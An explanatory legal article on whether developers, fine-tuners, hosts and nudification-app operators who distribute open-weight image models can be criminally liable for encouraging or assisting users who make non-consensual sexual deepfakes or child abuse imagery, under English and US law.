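# Can distributing open-weight image models amount to encouraging or assisting crime?

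## Open-weight image models, who distributes them, and the crimes their users commit

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description into a picture. Some developers let the public use their models only through a website or an app. Others publish the model itself as files that anyone can copy, run and alter. Artists, advertisers and animators use these open-weight models for ordinary purposes. Other people use them to make sexual pictures of real women without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

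The person who makes or shares such a picture may well commit a crime, but it is less clear whether anyone else does. The company that trained the model, the hobbyist who adapted it, the site that stored it and the business that sold access to it will usually never have heard of the victim, and a general image model has plenty of lawful uses. Criminal law has general rules on encouraging or helping others to offend, but lawmakers and judges developed them long before anyone could download an image model. Applying them takes some knowledge of what the files are, who handles them, and which of the user's acts are criminal.

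### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An image model consists almost entirely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, a computer adds random noise to an enormous collection of captioned pictures and adjusts the weights until the model can recover a picture from noise. The finished model can then produce a new picture from a caption and fresh noise. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download.

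*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) distinguishes closed from open models by the developer's control over their use. A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can see every request and refuse it. The developer can do neither when an open model runs on a user's machine.

In 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 only as an online service. The company filtered explicit pictures out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, checked the generated images, and suspended suspicious accounts. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) reports no known evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Four months after that release, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.0, along with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit output. The licence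 was nearly unenforceable because the company couldn't monitor what people did on their own computers. Anyone who had downloaded the system could also switch off the filter. Stability AI had trained the model on loosely curated web data that contained a good deal of pornography and some CSAM.

Researchers disagree about how much a developer could have done to hinder misuse, which matters for any argument about blame. Kamachee and colleagues argue that carefully filtering training data and building safeguards into the weights make misuse significantly harder, even if they don't prevent it. Hawkins and colleagues recommend similar measures but expect less of them, since users can so easily train a model further. OpenAI filtered DALL-E 2's training data but also kept the model closed, so nobody can tell from that case how much the filtering alone achieved.

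A developer also cannot undo a release. Ronson and Grewal (2026), two London lawyers, give the example of DeepNude, a 2019 program that produced fake nudes from photographs. Its makers withdrew it after a public outcry, but they also published its source code, and many later services ran on that code.

### Fine-tuning, and why a LoRA is so cheap

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it produces. Someone might fine-tune a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Someone who fine-tunes on photographs of one woman gets a model that can depict her in scenes where nobody photographed her.

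In its plain form this is expensive, because the computer may have to adjust every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the work. Take one layer of a model whose weights form a square grid, or matrix, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 values. LoRA leaves all of them frozen and trains two thin matrices alongside: *B*, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A*, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them gives a matrix of the same size as the original, so the two can simply be added:

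$$W' = W + BA$$

Each thin matrix holds 65,536 values, so the two together hold 131,072, or about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in the original layer. The number 16 is the rank of the addition. The rank limits how complicated the change to the layer can be, but a rank of 16 is often enough to teach a model a new style or a new face.

A user can therefore train a LoRA with as few as 20 pictures of a person and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer, according to model descriptions and tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues collected. Because a LoRA contains only the thin matrices, it can't produce a picture until a user combines it with the base model it was trained for. Every picture made with a LoRA therefore depends on at least two suppliers, who may never have been in contact.

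### Four roles between the release and the picture

An invented case shows who those suppliers are. A company (the base developer) trains a general image model and publishes the weights. A hobbyist (the fine-tuner) fine-tunes the model on explicit photographs so that it renders naked bodies convincingly, and publishes the result as a small LoRA file. A website (the host) stores the file with many thousands of others, displays its name, description and download count, and lets anyone download it. A businesswoman (the app operator) downloads the base model and the LoRA, runs both on rented servers, and charges customers a few dollars to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Her service is called a nudification tool. One of her customers uploads a colleague's holiday picture.

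The four differ widely in how closely they are involved with that customer. The base developer acted once, perhaps years earlier, and knows only that some people will misuse the model, as a carmaker knows that some drivers will speed. The fine-tuner picked the training pictures and wrote the description, so he knows what his file is for, though not who will use it or on whom. The host probably hasn't looked at the file, but it can do so at any time and, unlike the developer, can stop supplying new users. The app operator makes the picture on her own machines, could inspect every request, and charges for each one.

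Kamachee and colleagues describe a loop in which people download a model, modify it and upload it again, so in practice a file may have passed through several fine-tuners by the time an app operator picks it up. One organisation can also fill two roles, as when a host both stores models and supplies the computing power to train them. One large host reported that its users trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024, on every kind of subject.

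Some users generate images without going through an app operator. The US Justice Department alleges that Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man arrested in 2024, used Stable Diffusion to create thousands of realistic sexual images of young children. The anti-trafficking group PACT says in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* that he modified the model to do it. If that is right, the only other people involved were those who had made and distributed the model files.

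### How many published models depict real people

The best count of such models comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who worked from public listings and generated no pictures. They first collected the record of every model tagged "Celebrity" on a large model-sharing site, where uploaders use the tag for models of identifiable people. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14.9 million downloads in total, and uploaders had labelled 80% of them as LoRAs. The site launched in November 2022, and its users added almost 2,400 of the models in December 2024 alone.

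The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than a thousand of the models had an Instagram tag, and one woman depicted by a model had fewer than 10,000 followers there. The fine-tuners were a fairly small group, with 2,804 accounts in all. About half of the accounts had uploaded a single model, and one had uploaded 975.

For the second part of the study, the researchers looked only at variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open model from Black Forest Labs, on that site and on a second, more general repository. They excluded little-used files and labelled the remaining 15,349 models by hand from their names and descriptions. A little over 2,000 depicted real people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Of the models depicting real people, 96% depicted women.

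These figures are solid evidence that people publish and download models of real individuals in large numbers, but weaker evidence about sexual use. Of the 34,439 models, 14.5% carried the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude" and 46 the tag "nsfw". In the hand-labelled set, 257 models counted as both sexual and of a real person, mostly because the person worked in adult entertainment. Hawkins and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that uploaders word their listings to stay within the sites' rules. A few uploaders were more open. One wrote that he had trained his model on explicit pictures and that its output tended to be explicit too. Still, a download is not a crime, and a user can make an innocent portrait with a model of an actress. For a criminal lawyer, the occasional admissions in the descriptions may be more useful than the totals, because they bear on a particular fine-tuner's state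 of mind.

The study also leaves out models that people keep to themselves or share in private groups, where the researchers expect most CSAM models to be. They found no models on public display that were designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. The problem still appears to be large. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the main American clearing house for child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, although some concerned things other than images, such as AI-written grooming guides.

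Kamachee and colleagues have since studied video models. They counted explicit variants without separating out those depicting real people, so their numbers don't update the earlier ones. They also found that few base developers are involved. Of ten open video-model families, one accounted for 62% of the search hits for explicit models on a leading host and an archive of that host, compared with 41% of the hits for other models.

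### A few terms of criminal law

Most offences have two parts, and a prosecutor normally has to prove both. The conduct element is what a person must do to commit the offence, together with any circumstances that must be present, such as the victim's lack of consent. The mental element is the state of mind the person must have when doing it, such as intention, knowledge, belief or recklessness.

A user who makes or shares an unlawful picture commits the principal offence. Someone who helped or encouraged that crime can also be guilty of it as an accessory; the traditional English formula is "aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring". If the user's act was lawful or never took place, no one can be liable as an accessory to it.

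By contrast, an inchoate offence, such as attempt or conspiracy, is complete before the crime it relates to happens, and is still an offence if that crime never happens.

### England: making, requesting and sharing

Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, even for private use. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created the offence by adding section 66E to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The conduct element is creating a "purported intimate image" of another person who does not consent. This means an image that appears to be a photograph or film of the person, as an adult, in an intimate state, which broadly covers nudity, underwear and sexual acts. The mental element is intending to create the image and not reasonably believing that the person consents. Motive is irrelevant. A reasonable excuse is a defence,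 but the defendant has to prove it. Only magistrates try the offence, and the maximum sentence is currently six months in prison.

Section 66F covers a person who asks someone else to create the picture. The request can be general or specific, and accepting an offer or meeting its conditions also counts. The requester is guilty whether or not anyone creates the picture, so the offence is inchoate in character. The person who receives the request may be anywhere in the world. For suppliers of models, the creation offence is likely to matter more. In the same Act, Parliament put requesting on a list of offences that courts must disregard, for part of the law on encouraging or assisting crime, when they decide whether an act was capable of assisting an offence.

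Sharing has been criminal for longer than creation. Since January 2024, the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* has made it an offence to intentionally share a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The phrase "appears to show" includes deepfakes. The basic offence carries a maximum of six months in prison, the same as creation. The maximum rises to two years if the sharer wants to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acts for someone's sexual gratification. Threatening to share also carries up to two years, and the prosecution need not prove that the picture exists.

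These offences do not cover an adult making sexual images of a consenting partner or of a person who does not exist. Section 66E does not cover a drawing that nobody could mistake for a photograph, or a fake that is embarrassing but not intimate. Merely keeping a deepfake that someone else made is not an offence under any of the three provisions.

Creating these images privately without consent is no longer lawful, but the ban is hard to enforce. If a user never shares the image, Ronson and Grewal expect detection to be "exceptionally difficult, if not impossible". They are writing about online services, which at least keep records of who requested what. When someone runs a model on a home computer, nobody else has such records. If that person never shares the images, the model's suppliers may be the only people involved whom the police can find.

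Indecent pictures of children come under an older and much stricter law, the *Protection of Children Act 1978*. It makes it an offence to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, or to possess one with a view to distributing it. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. If the overall impression is of a person under 18, the law treats the picture as one of a child, even if no real child exists. Courts read "make" broadly. The law firm Olliers, in *Artificial intelligence (AI) and indecent images*, cites *R v Bowden*, where the judges took it to mean "to cause to exist, to produce by action, to bring about". That reading covers even downloading an image, and it plainly covers generating one with a model.

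Images that do not look like photographs fall under a different offence. The College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* describes the case of Hugh Nelson, whose computer-made images resembled cartoons. Prosecution guidance allows high-quality AI images to be charged as pseudo-photographs, but Nelson's did not meet that standard. For such material, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) points to a 2009 Act that makes it a crime to possess non-photographic images of children that are pornographic and also grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene. Merely possessing realistic images is also an offence, under a 1988 Act.

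Under the 1978 Act, a pseudo-photograph includes electronic data "capable of conversion" into an indecent pseudo-photograph. The phrase more naturally covers data that encodes a particular image, as an ordinary picture file does, though a model file is also, in a sense, data that a computer can turn into such pictures. Parliament seems to have assumed the narrower reading, because it created separate offences for making or supplying image generators in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

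### The United States: publication, obscenity and the private user

American federal law covers the same pictures under different rules, within limits set by the Constitution. The basic definition of CSAM, in section 2256(8) of the federal criminal code, covers visual depictions of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, including pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears in them. Pictures of wholly invented children are harder to prosecute, because the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, does not allow a general ban on virtual CSAM. In these cases prosecutors therefore use section 1466A, which covers obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, since obscenity is a narrow category that the First Amendment does not protect. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a federal appeals court rejected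 a defendant's argument that he could lawfully receive obscene anime images because the children in them were fictional.

Keeping such images at home may be constitutionally protected in the United States, even when producing them is a crime. Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, distributing and possessing images he allegedly made with Stable Diffusion, and with sending some to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge but refused to dismiss the others. The dismissal rested on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court recognised a right to possess obscene material at home. The government appealed, but three Seventh Circuit judges unanimously upheld the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). PACT describes the ruling as limited to home possession of AI-generated images that depict no particular child.

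For adults the main federal statute is U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its target is publication. A person commits the offence by using an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that software has created or altered and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. For an adult victim the prosecution must also show that:

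- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed in public, or commercially, what the picture shows;
- the picture is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended harm, or publication caused it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. When the victim is a minor, the prosecution must instead prove intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. Older statutes continue to govern material that already counts as CSAM. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor.

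The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not prohibit making, requesting or keeping a sexual deepfake of an adult. Nor does it cover a crude fake that fools nobody. It may not cover all sharing either, because Congress did not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a court could read the word to mean sharing with the public, which would exclude emailing or direct messaging the picture to one other person, although one federal court gave publishing a wider meaning in a different context. State laws differ and may prohibit some of what the Act does not.

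This gap matters for suppliers because a person can be an accessory only if there is a principal offence. A user in Chicago who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague and keeps it to himself commits no offence under this Act, so whoever supplied the model has not assisted a federal crime of this kind. The exception would be an app operator, if delivering the picture to the customer is itself publication. In London, the same user would have committed the creation offence as soon as the picture existed.

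## Encouraging or assisting a crime that need not happen: English law

In England and Wales, a person who supplies a tool for crime can be guilty of an offence even if nobody ever uses the tool. Under the older common law, a supplier was an accessory only if the crime took place, while anyone who urged another person to offend was guilty of incitement whether or not it did. A supplier who helped without urging was therefore neither an accessory nor guilty of incitement if the customer never committed the crime. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, considered this a defect. Parliament drew on its proposals for Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which replaced incitement with three new offences from 1 October 2008.

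Each of the three requires an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" an offence. They differ in what the person must have in mind:

- Under section 44, the person intends to encourage or assist the offence.
- Under section 45, the person believes that someone will commit the offence and that the act will encourage or assist it.
- Under section 46, the person believes that someone will commit at least one of several offences, without knowing which, and that the act will encourage or assist at least one of them.

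Under section 49(1), a supplier can commit any of the three offences even if the user never commits a crime, but the maximum sentence still depends on the crime the supplier is charged with encouraging or assisting. If the charge refers only to creating a sexual deepfake of an adult, the supplier faces the same six-month maximum as the user. The maximum is much higher if the charge refers to making CSAM.

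### When is publishing a file an act capable of assisting?

In *S & H v R* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that the test is objective, so the act must in fact be capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, whatever the defendant thought about it. Distributing an image model easily meets this test because the model can make the illegal image. A LoRA can't make anything without a base model, but many useful aids to crime do nothing by themselves. In *R v Jason Russo & Ors* (2025), three men who had sold encrypted phones to drug dealers argued that a phone can help people agree to supply drugs but can't help them supply drugs. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because an organiser who never touches the drugs still has to make arrangements with the people who do.

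Nobody has to receive the help either. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Secondary Liability* gives the example of someone who posts a message online encouraging others to offend. The act is complete once the message is posted, even if the person who later commits the crime never reads it. By the same reasoning, a fine-tuner has done the act once the file is publicly available. The download count then matters mainly as evidence of what he believed.

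Under sections 45 and 46, a court must disregard the Part 2 offences themselves and the listed offences, which include requesting a deepfake. A prosecutor therefore can't argue under either section that a developer assisted a fine-tuner whose own crime was to assist users. The official explanatory notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007* confirm that believing someone will go on to assist a third person is not enough, although intending it can be an offence under section 44. This limit protects developers less than it might seem to, because a user who runs a LoRA also runs the base model. The developer has therefore supplied the user directly, and the prosecutor can leave the fine-tuner out of the argument.

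Timing may help a developer more. A company that released its weights in 2022 can't have assisted an offence of creating adult deepfakes that came into force in 2026. This argument doesn't extend to the CSAM offences, which are much older. And if the company still offers the weights today, a court could treat that as a fresh act, or as part of a "course of conduct", which the Act allows to count as an act.

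### Intention and belief

Section 44 is the hardest of the three to prove against someone who publishes a general tool. Under section 44(2), a person does not intend to assist an offence merely because the assistance was a foreseeable result of the act. A base developer's knowledge that some people will abuse its model therefore doesn't amount to intention on its own, even if that knowledge led it to forbid abuse in its licence.

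Under sections 45 and 46, the supplier need not want anyone to offend but must actually believe that someone will. In its guidance *Inchoate offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to interpret "belief" as courts do in cases about handling stolen goods. Suspicion is not enough, even if the defendant deliberately avoided finding out more. A jury may still treat that avoidance as evidence that he knew or believed the truth.

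The supplier must also believe that a crime will happen. In *S & H*, the prosecution argued that section 46 should require only a belief that one of the offences *might* happen. The Court of Appeal had "considerable difficulty" with this, because Parliament had written "will". The supplier need not be sure which crime will follow. The explanatory notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007* give the example of a man who lends a van to someone he is sure will commit either robbery or arson, though he does not know which.

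Section 49(7) relaxes the requirement a little by making it enough to believe that the crime will happen if certain conditions are met. In the official example, a man gives a friend money to persuade a car's owner to lend them the car, and tells the friend to take it anyway if the owner refuses. The man's belief is sufficient because he expects the theft to happen if the owner refuses.

### Where recklessness is enough

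Section 47(5) separates the act that the user will do from the user's state of mind and from any circumstances or consequences that make the act criminal. The supplier must intend or believe that the user will do the act, but recklessness about the rest can be enough.

The recklessness must be the supplier's. The trial judge in *S & H* thought it was the user's that mattered, but the prosecution accepted on appeal that he was wrong. The Court of Appeal added that the recklessness must be subjective, which broadly means that the person saw the risk and unreasonably took it. The explanatory notes give an example of someone who is not reckless in this sense. A woman who has drunk too much asks a friend to drive her home, and neither of them knows that a court disqualified the friend from driving the day before. The friend still commits an offence, because that crime does not require knowledge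 of the disqualification, but the woman does not, because she never thought of the risk.

For the offence of creating a sexual deepfake of an adult, the rules work out as follows.

| Part of the user's crime | What the supplier must have in mind |
|---|---|
| The user creates an apparent intimate image of a real person | Intention that it will happen (section 44), or belief that it will (sections 45 and 46) |
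| That person does not consent | Belief, or awareness of the risk; under section 44, intention also suffices |
| The user does not reasonably believe that the person consents | Belief, or awareness of the risk; it is also enough if the supplier would have had the same fault in the user's place |

The last two rows make it difficult for a supplier to defend himself by saying he hoped users would act lawfully. Suppose a fine-tuner publishes a file for undressing people in photographs and adds a line telling users to obtain permission. If he believes people will use it on photographs of real women, his hope that the women would agree does not protect him. He only has to have seen the risk that they wouldn't, and the warning suggests that he did.

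The first row is open to argument, because the Act doesn't define where an act ends and its circumstances begin. A prosecutor could describe the act as just "creating a picture" and treat the fact that the picture shows a real person undressed as a circumstance. Every developer of an image model believes that users will create pictures, so the prosecutor would then only need to prove recklessness about the circumstances. A court should be slow to accept this reading, because it would deprive the word "will" of most of its effect, and because making an intimate image is what the user sets out to do. The reading makes little difference for a nudification tool, since its users nearly always start from a photograph of a real person.

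### Chemicals, lamps and phones

The leading cases on suppliers concern drugs. In *S & H*, prosecutors alleged that Omar Sadique and another man were involved in a national business that supplied benzocaine, lignocaine, acids and other chemicals. Drug dealers mix some of these chemicals with cocaine to make it go further. The two men argued before trial that section 46 was too vague to satisfy the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument and advised prosecutors to use a separate charge for each class of drug.

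Sadique returned to the same court in 2013 after his conviction, and it was less strict about the charges. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, the judges approved a single charge covering both class A and class B drugs. The two rulings differed over how to draft the charge, but the approved wording still alleged a belief that such offences "would be committed".

*R v Rowlands* (2019) also concerned benzocaine, which is not a controlled drug and is not illegal in itself to sell. Steven Rowlands's sales were criminal because he believed that his customers would use it to supply drugs. He got the idea of selling it from a conversation with a cocaine dealer. He advertised it on eBay, ordered it from a supplier in China and made about £130 a kilogram. He supplied around 21 kilograms over seven months, and the police intercepted one more. The Court of Appeal upheld his sentence of three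 years and four months.

The case shows that openly advertising a lawful product can lead to prison. It gives less guidance on how to prove belief, because Rowlands confessed in interview and pleaded guilty. Larger suppliers can face severe penalties. The LCCSA's *R v Mark Watling* (2012), a short note by a London solicitors' association, records that 15 years was an appropriate starting point for a man who imported substantial quantities of benzocaine and supplied it for cutting cocaine.

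Hydroponic equipment, used to grow plants without soil, is closer to an image model because many people buy it for innocent reasons. In *Dang & Ors v R* (2014), the Court of Appeal considered a family business that sold pots, ventilation boxes and other equipment to cannabis growers across Britain and Ireland. The defence maintained that about half of the sales went to legitimate companies. Prosecutors had charged the family with conspiracy, meaning an agreement to commit a crime. The court approved a direction to the jury that each defendant had to intend that other people would grow cannabis with the equipment. A "generalised awareness" that customers may use it unlawfully was not enough.

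That ruling concerned conspiracy, which requires the seller to share the grower's purpose, so it does not settle how section 45 or 46 of the 2007 Act would apply to the same shop. Under those sections, a seller who does not share that purpose can still be guilty if he believes that a customer will grow cannabis and that the lamps will help. A seller who knows only that someone could use the lamps that way is not guilty under either law.

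#### Russo and the encrypted phones

Jason Russo managed a branch of a car-repair chain in Luton. He and two colleagues, Jamil Ahmed and Mohammed Miah, supplied more than 50 phones that ran EncroChat, a heavily encrypted messaging service. A phone cost about £1,500, including a six-month subscription. Customers came through a friend of Russo's and paid in cash. The sellers delivered the phones by hand at prearranged meeting points away from their homes and the garage. At least ten of the customers were later convicted of conspiring to supply class A drugs.

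The prosecution charged the sellers with conspiracy to commit the section 46 offence. The sellers argued that this was not a crime known to law, relying on an earlier ruling that nobody can conspire to aid and abet. The Court of Appeal distinguished that ruling because an accessory's guilt depends on whether someone else offends, whereas the section 46 offence is complete when the supplier acts. The judges quoted a criticism from a criminal law textbook that this stretches liability "so far that one begins to ask where criminal liability ends", but declined to say whether it was fair. The ruling could affect people who work together on a fine-tuned model, because their agreement could be an offence before they publish anything.

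Two other parts of the judgment matter more for open-weight models. First, the people assisted need not be identified. The judges thought that a single ordinary charge under section 46 could have covered the whole series of sales without naming any customer, though they added that customers' identities would clearly be relevant to what a seller believed. Second, the judges recorded that there was no evidence of anyone using an EncroChat device except for crime, although French police had passed on data from more than 7,400 accounts. The phones couldn't use Wi-Fi, did much less than a cheap smartphone and cost far more, so a jury could infer a good deal from a person's decision to buy one.

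Nobody could draw that inference from a download of a general image model. The base developer holds no secret meetings, and none of its customers sends it a photograph of cocaine, as one of Russo's did. A nudification model is much more like the phones. Its features give customers an obvious reason to want it, and acting on that reason is usually a crime in England.

### Does a statistical certainty count as a belief?

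Someone who puts a model online usually knows nothing about any individual downloader. He may still know a lot about downloaders in general. Suppose that 10,000 people download a file and that each has a 0.1% chance of using it to commit an offence, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, so the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

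or 99.995%. On average, ten of the downloaders would offend. The result depends heavily on scale. With 100 downloaders the chance is only about 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is about 63%. If the publisher understands all this, does he believe that an offence "will be committed"?

The argument for liability starts with the wording of the Act, which refers to the offence and has no provision requiring the supplier to know the offender. In *S & H*, the Court of Appeal said expressly that a defendant need not know who will commit the crime or who the victim will be. A belief about the future also need not be certain. In Russo's case, the judges adopted an older remark that nobody can be certain about goods that have yet to arrive, but that a firm belief is enough. A publisher who accepts the figure of 99.995% is more certain than most people who sell benzocaine to a stranger. Someone who posts a file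 online makes one decision to release it to everybody, so there is no need to consider each downloader separately.

A defendant would reply that a court should consider each recipient separately. He believes that each one will almost certainly behave lawfully, so if each supply is a separate act, he never has the necessary belief. The prosecution could try to join the supplies into a course of conduct, but in Russo's case the Court of Appeal described such a course as a series of acts with "a continuity of purpose", and the continuing purpose there was to help people supply drugs. A developer's continuing purpose may be entirely lawful.

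The defendant could also object that the argument would apply to too many people. Anyone who sells enough kitchen knives, cars or prepaid phones can be practically certain that a customer will commit a crime with one. If Parliament meant that kind of belief, every large retailer commits the offence unless it can establish a defence. Including conditional beliefs makes the problem worse. A developer surely believes that a downloader will make illegal pictures *if* he is the sort of person who does that. If section 49(7) covered a condition like this, "will" would mean no more than "might", a reading the court refused to adopt in *S & H*.

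Another weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the publisher knows the rate of offending and that downloaders act independently. Suppose instead that he thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is useless for making fake nudes, so nobody will offend with it, and a 50% chance that it works and 0.2% of users will. The average risk per person is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one offence falls to about 50%, because there will be none if the model doesn't work. A jury would have to decide what the defendant actually believed, so a calculation made by an expert witness for the trial would not be enough if he never held the belief it supports.

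On the Act's wording alone, the prosecution has the stronger argument where a publisher really is sure that someone will commit a particular kind of offence. The comparison with knives is a good reason for restraint, but the Act's separate defence of acting reasonably can address it. Still, none of the suppliers in the drugs cases was convicted solely on the statistical likelihood that some customers would offend. In each case, something about the customers, the product or the seller's dealings with them pointed to crime, and a prosecutor would be unwise to bring a case over a model without similar evidence.

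### Encouragement by advertisement

A publisher can also commit these offences by encouraging people. Two cases on the old law of incitement remain useful here. In *Invicta Plastics v Clare* (1976), a company used a motoring magazine to advertise a device that warned drivers when they were near police radar. Using the device without a licence was an offence. The High Court held that the advertisement, read as a whole, incited readers to use it. In *R v Marlow* (1997), the defendant sold about 500 copies of a book he had written on growing cannabis. He said it was a contribution to the debate about legalisation, but the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for incitement.

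In both cases the encouragement went to strangers, and the prosecution did not have to prove that any reader had been persuaded. Both cases also depended on content. An advertisement that presents a product as a means of doing something unlawful is different from one that merely announces that the product exists. A page promising that a model can undress any woman from a holiday photograph very probably encourages crime, while a page that gives the model's file size and recommended settings does not.

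The 2007 Act is broader in one respect than the old offence of incitement. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, incitement required the inciter to intend or believe that the other person, if he did as urged, would act with the fault required for the crime. Under the Act, recklessness about this is enough. The older cases are therefore a fairly cautious guide to what an uploader may write in a description.

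### Acting reasonably

Section 50 gives a defence to a person who acted reasonably in the circumstances he knew about or reasonably believed to exist. The defendant has to prove it. The court considers, among other things, how serious the anticipated offence is, what purpose the defendant claims to have had and any authority he claims to have acted under.

For a base developer, this is likely to be the main point of dispute. Supplying a general tool to artists and researchers is a respectable purpose, but the seriousness of CSAM weighs against the developer, and its precautions would matter a great deal. If a court accepted Kamachee and colleagues' view that filtering hinders misuse, a company that had removed explicit pictures of adults and all pictures of children from its data could argue that it had behaved reasonably even though it expected some abuse. A company that had trained on loosely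 filtered web data and ignored warnings would find that harder to argue.

The burden of proof is a serious drawback for an honest publisher, who may not want to publish in reliance on a defence he would have to prove at trial, even if he is confident of winning. Section 50 offers very little to someone who fine-tunes a nudification model, because it is hard to think of a reasonable purpose for giving such a tool to anonymous members of the public.

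### Publishers in other countries

Most people who publish image models do so from outside the United Kingdom. Under section 52(1), they can still be guilty of an offence if they know or believe that the act they anticipate "might" take place at least partly in England or Wales. In an example from the explanatory notes, English courts can try someone in Belgium who emails a person in London and encourages him to plant a bomb on the underground.

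Section 52(1) seems to require a belief that someone will do the act, but only a belief that the place might be England or Wales. A court that read it in this way could use the worldwide figure to decide whether the defendant believed that someone would do the act. That would matter if only 300 of the 10,000 downloaders lived in England or Wales, because the chance that at least one of those 300 commits an offence is about 26%, far too low for a belief that it will happen there. A defendant would object that an act in Ohio is not an offence under English law, so he never believed that someone would commit one.

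Deepfakes of adults raise a further complication about jurisdiction. According to the explanatory notes, the Sexual Offences Act 2003 has its own rules on jurisdiction, and these govern charges of encouraging or assisting offences under that Act. But section 52(5) provides only that nothing in section 52 *restricts* other rules under which English courts can try a case, which suggests that both sets of rules can apply. Explanatory notes are not law, so a prosecutor could rely on the text of the section, but a foreign publisher would have a credible argument that the 2003 Act's rules govern.

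Under section 54(5), prosecutors can't bring proceedings under Part 2 against a provider of "information society services" (broadly, commercial online services) established in the European Economic Area unless three conditions are met. The prosecution must be necessary on grounds of public policy, the service must harm or seriously threaten the public policy interest at stake, and the prosecution must be proportionate. A Californian company doesn't have this protection. A case about a nudification service would probably satisfy all three conditions. A German company that publishes a general model would have a stronger argument that prosecution is disproportionate, although it is doubtful whether giving files away counts as an information society service.

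### If a user does commit the crime

Once someone has made an unlawful picture, prosecutors can also consider accessory liability. The modern law comes from *R v Jogee* (2016), in which the UK Supreme Court held that an accessory must intend to encourage or assist the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. The court's press summary (2016) describes foresight as "simply evidence (albeit sometimes strong evidence)" of that intention. The decision corrected a mistake that had lasted about 30 years. Courts had held that if two people set out to commit one crime and one of them went on to commit another, his partner was also guilty of the second crime merely because he had foreseen that it might happen.

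A person can intend to assist a crime without wishing it to happen. The UK Supreme Court gave the example of an arms supplier who hands over weapons while it is still uncertain what the buyer will do. He can intend to help without positively intending any particular offence. It is also enough if the crime falls within a range that the helper meant to assist, as when a member of a terrorist group guided a car to a country inn, knowing that the passengers would attack it but not whether they would shoot or bomb. The CPS guidance narrows the arms example to a buyer who has no lawful purpose in having the weapon, whereas most people who download a general image model do have a lawful purpose.

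A supplier may therefore avoid one kind of liability but incur the other. Someone who intends to help a buyer commit whatever crime he chooses can be an accessory if a crime follows, even if he wasn't sure one would. This is why the Crown Prosecution Service calls the mental element of section 46 "arguably stricter". Someone who is sure a crime will follow, but regrets it, fits sections 45 and 46 better. Recklessness about consent is enough under Part 2, whereas an accessory must know the existing facts. The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to a publisher, because when he uploads the file the picture doesn't yet exist and the victim often hasn't been chosen.

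Accessory liability can also depend on how remote the help is from the crime. The help need not have changed the outcome, but the UK Supreme Court accepted that it can fade "to the point of mere background" by the time of the crime. A base developer whose 2022 release has passed through several rounds of fine-tuning would make that argument. It would fail against a charge under Part 2, because that offence is complete once the developer has acted with the necessary state of mind. Under Part 2, the prosecution also would not have to show which model the user had used, which can be difficult if he has deleted his files.

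### The base developer and the fine-tuner

Assuming its licence forbids abuse, the base developer in the invented case falls outside section 44 because it only foresees misuse. For a charge under section 45 or 46, a prosecutor would need evidence that people senior enough to represent the company actually believed that users would make CSAM or non-consensual deepfakes with the model. An internal risk assessment might well provide it. The company would then have to argue that a belief about a population is not a belief that a crime will happen or, failing that, rely on section 50. A careful company has a good chance of succeeding on one or the other. The position would be quite different if its staff had tested how well the model undressed real people and then advertised the results.

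The hobbyist who published the LoRA faces a much greater risk of liability if his description presents it as a way to undress people in photographs. He has chosen the training pictures for that purpose, and the description is evidence that he intends users to do it. Section 44 then applies regardless of the number of downloads. He can be guilty even if he is only reckless about consent and has never met a user. If the app operator in the same case builds her business on his file, he has assisted her crimes too, since she makes the pictures on her own machines.

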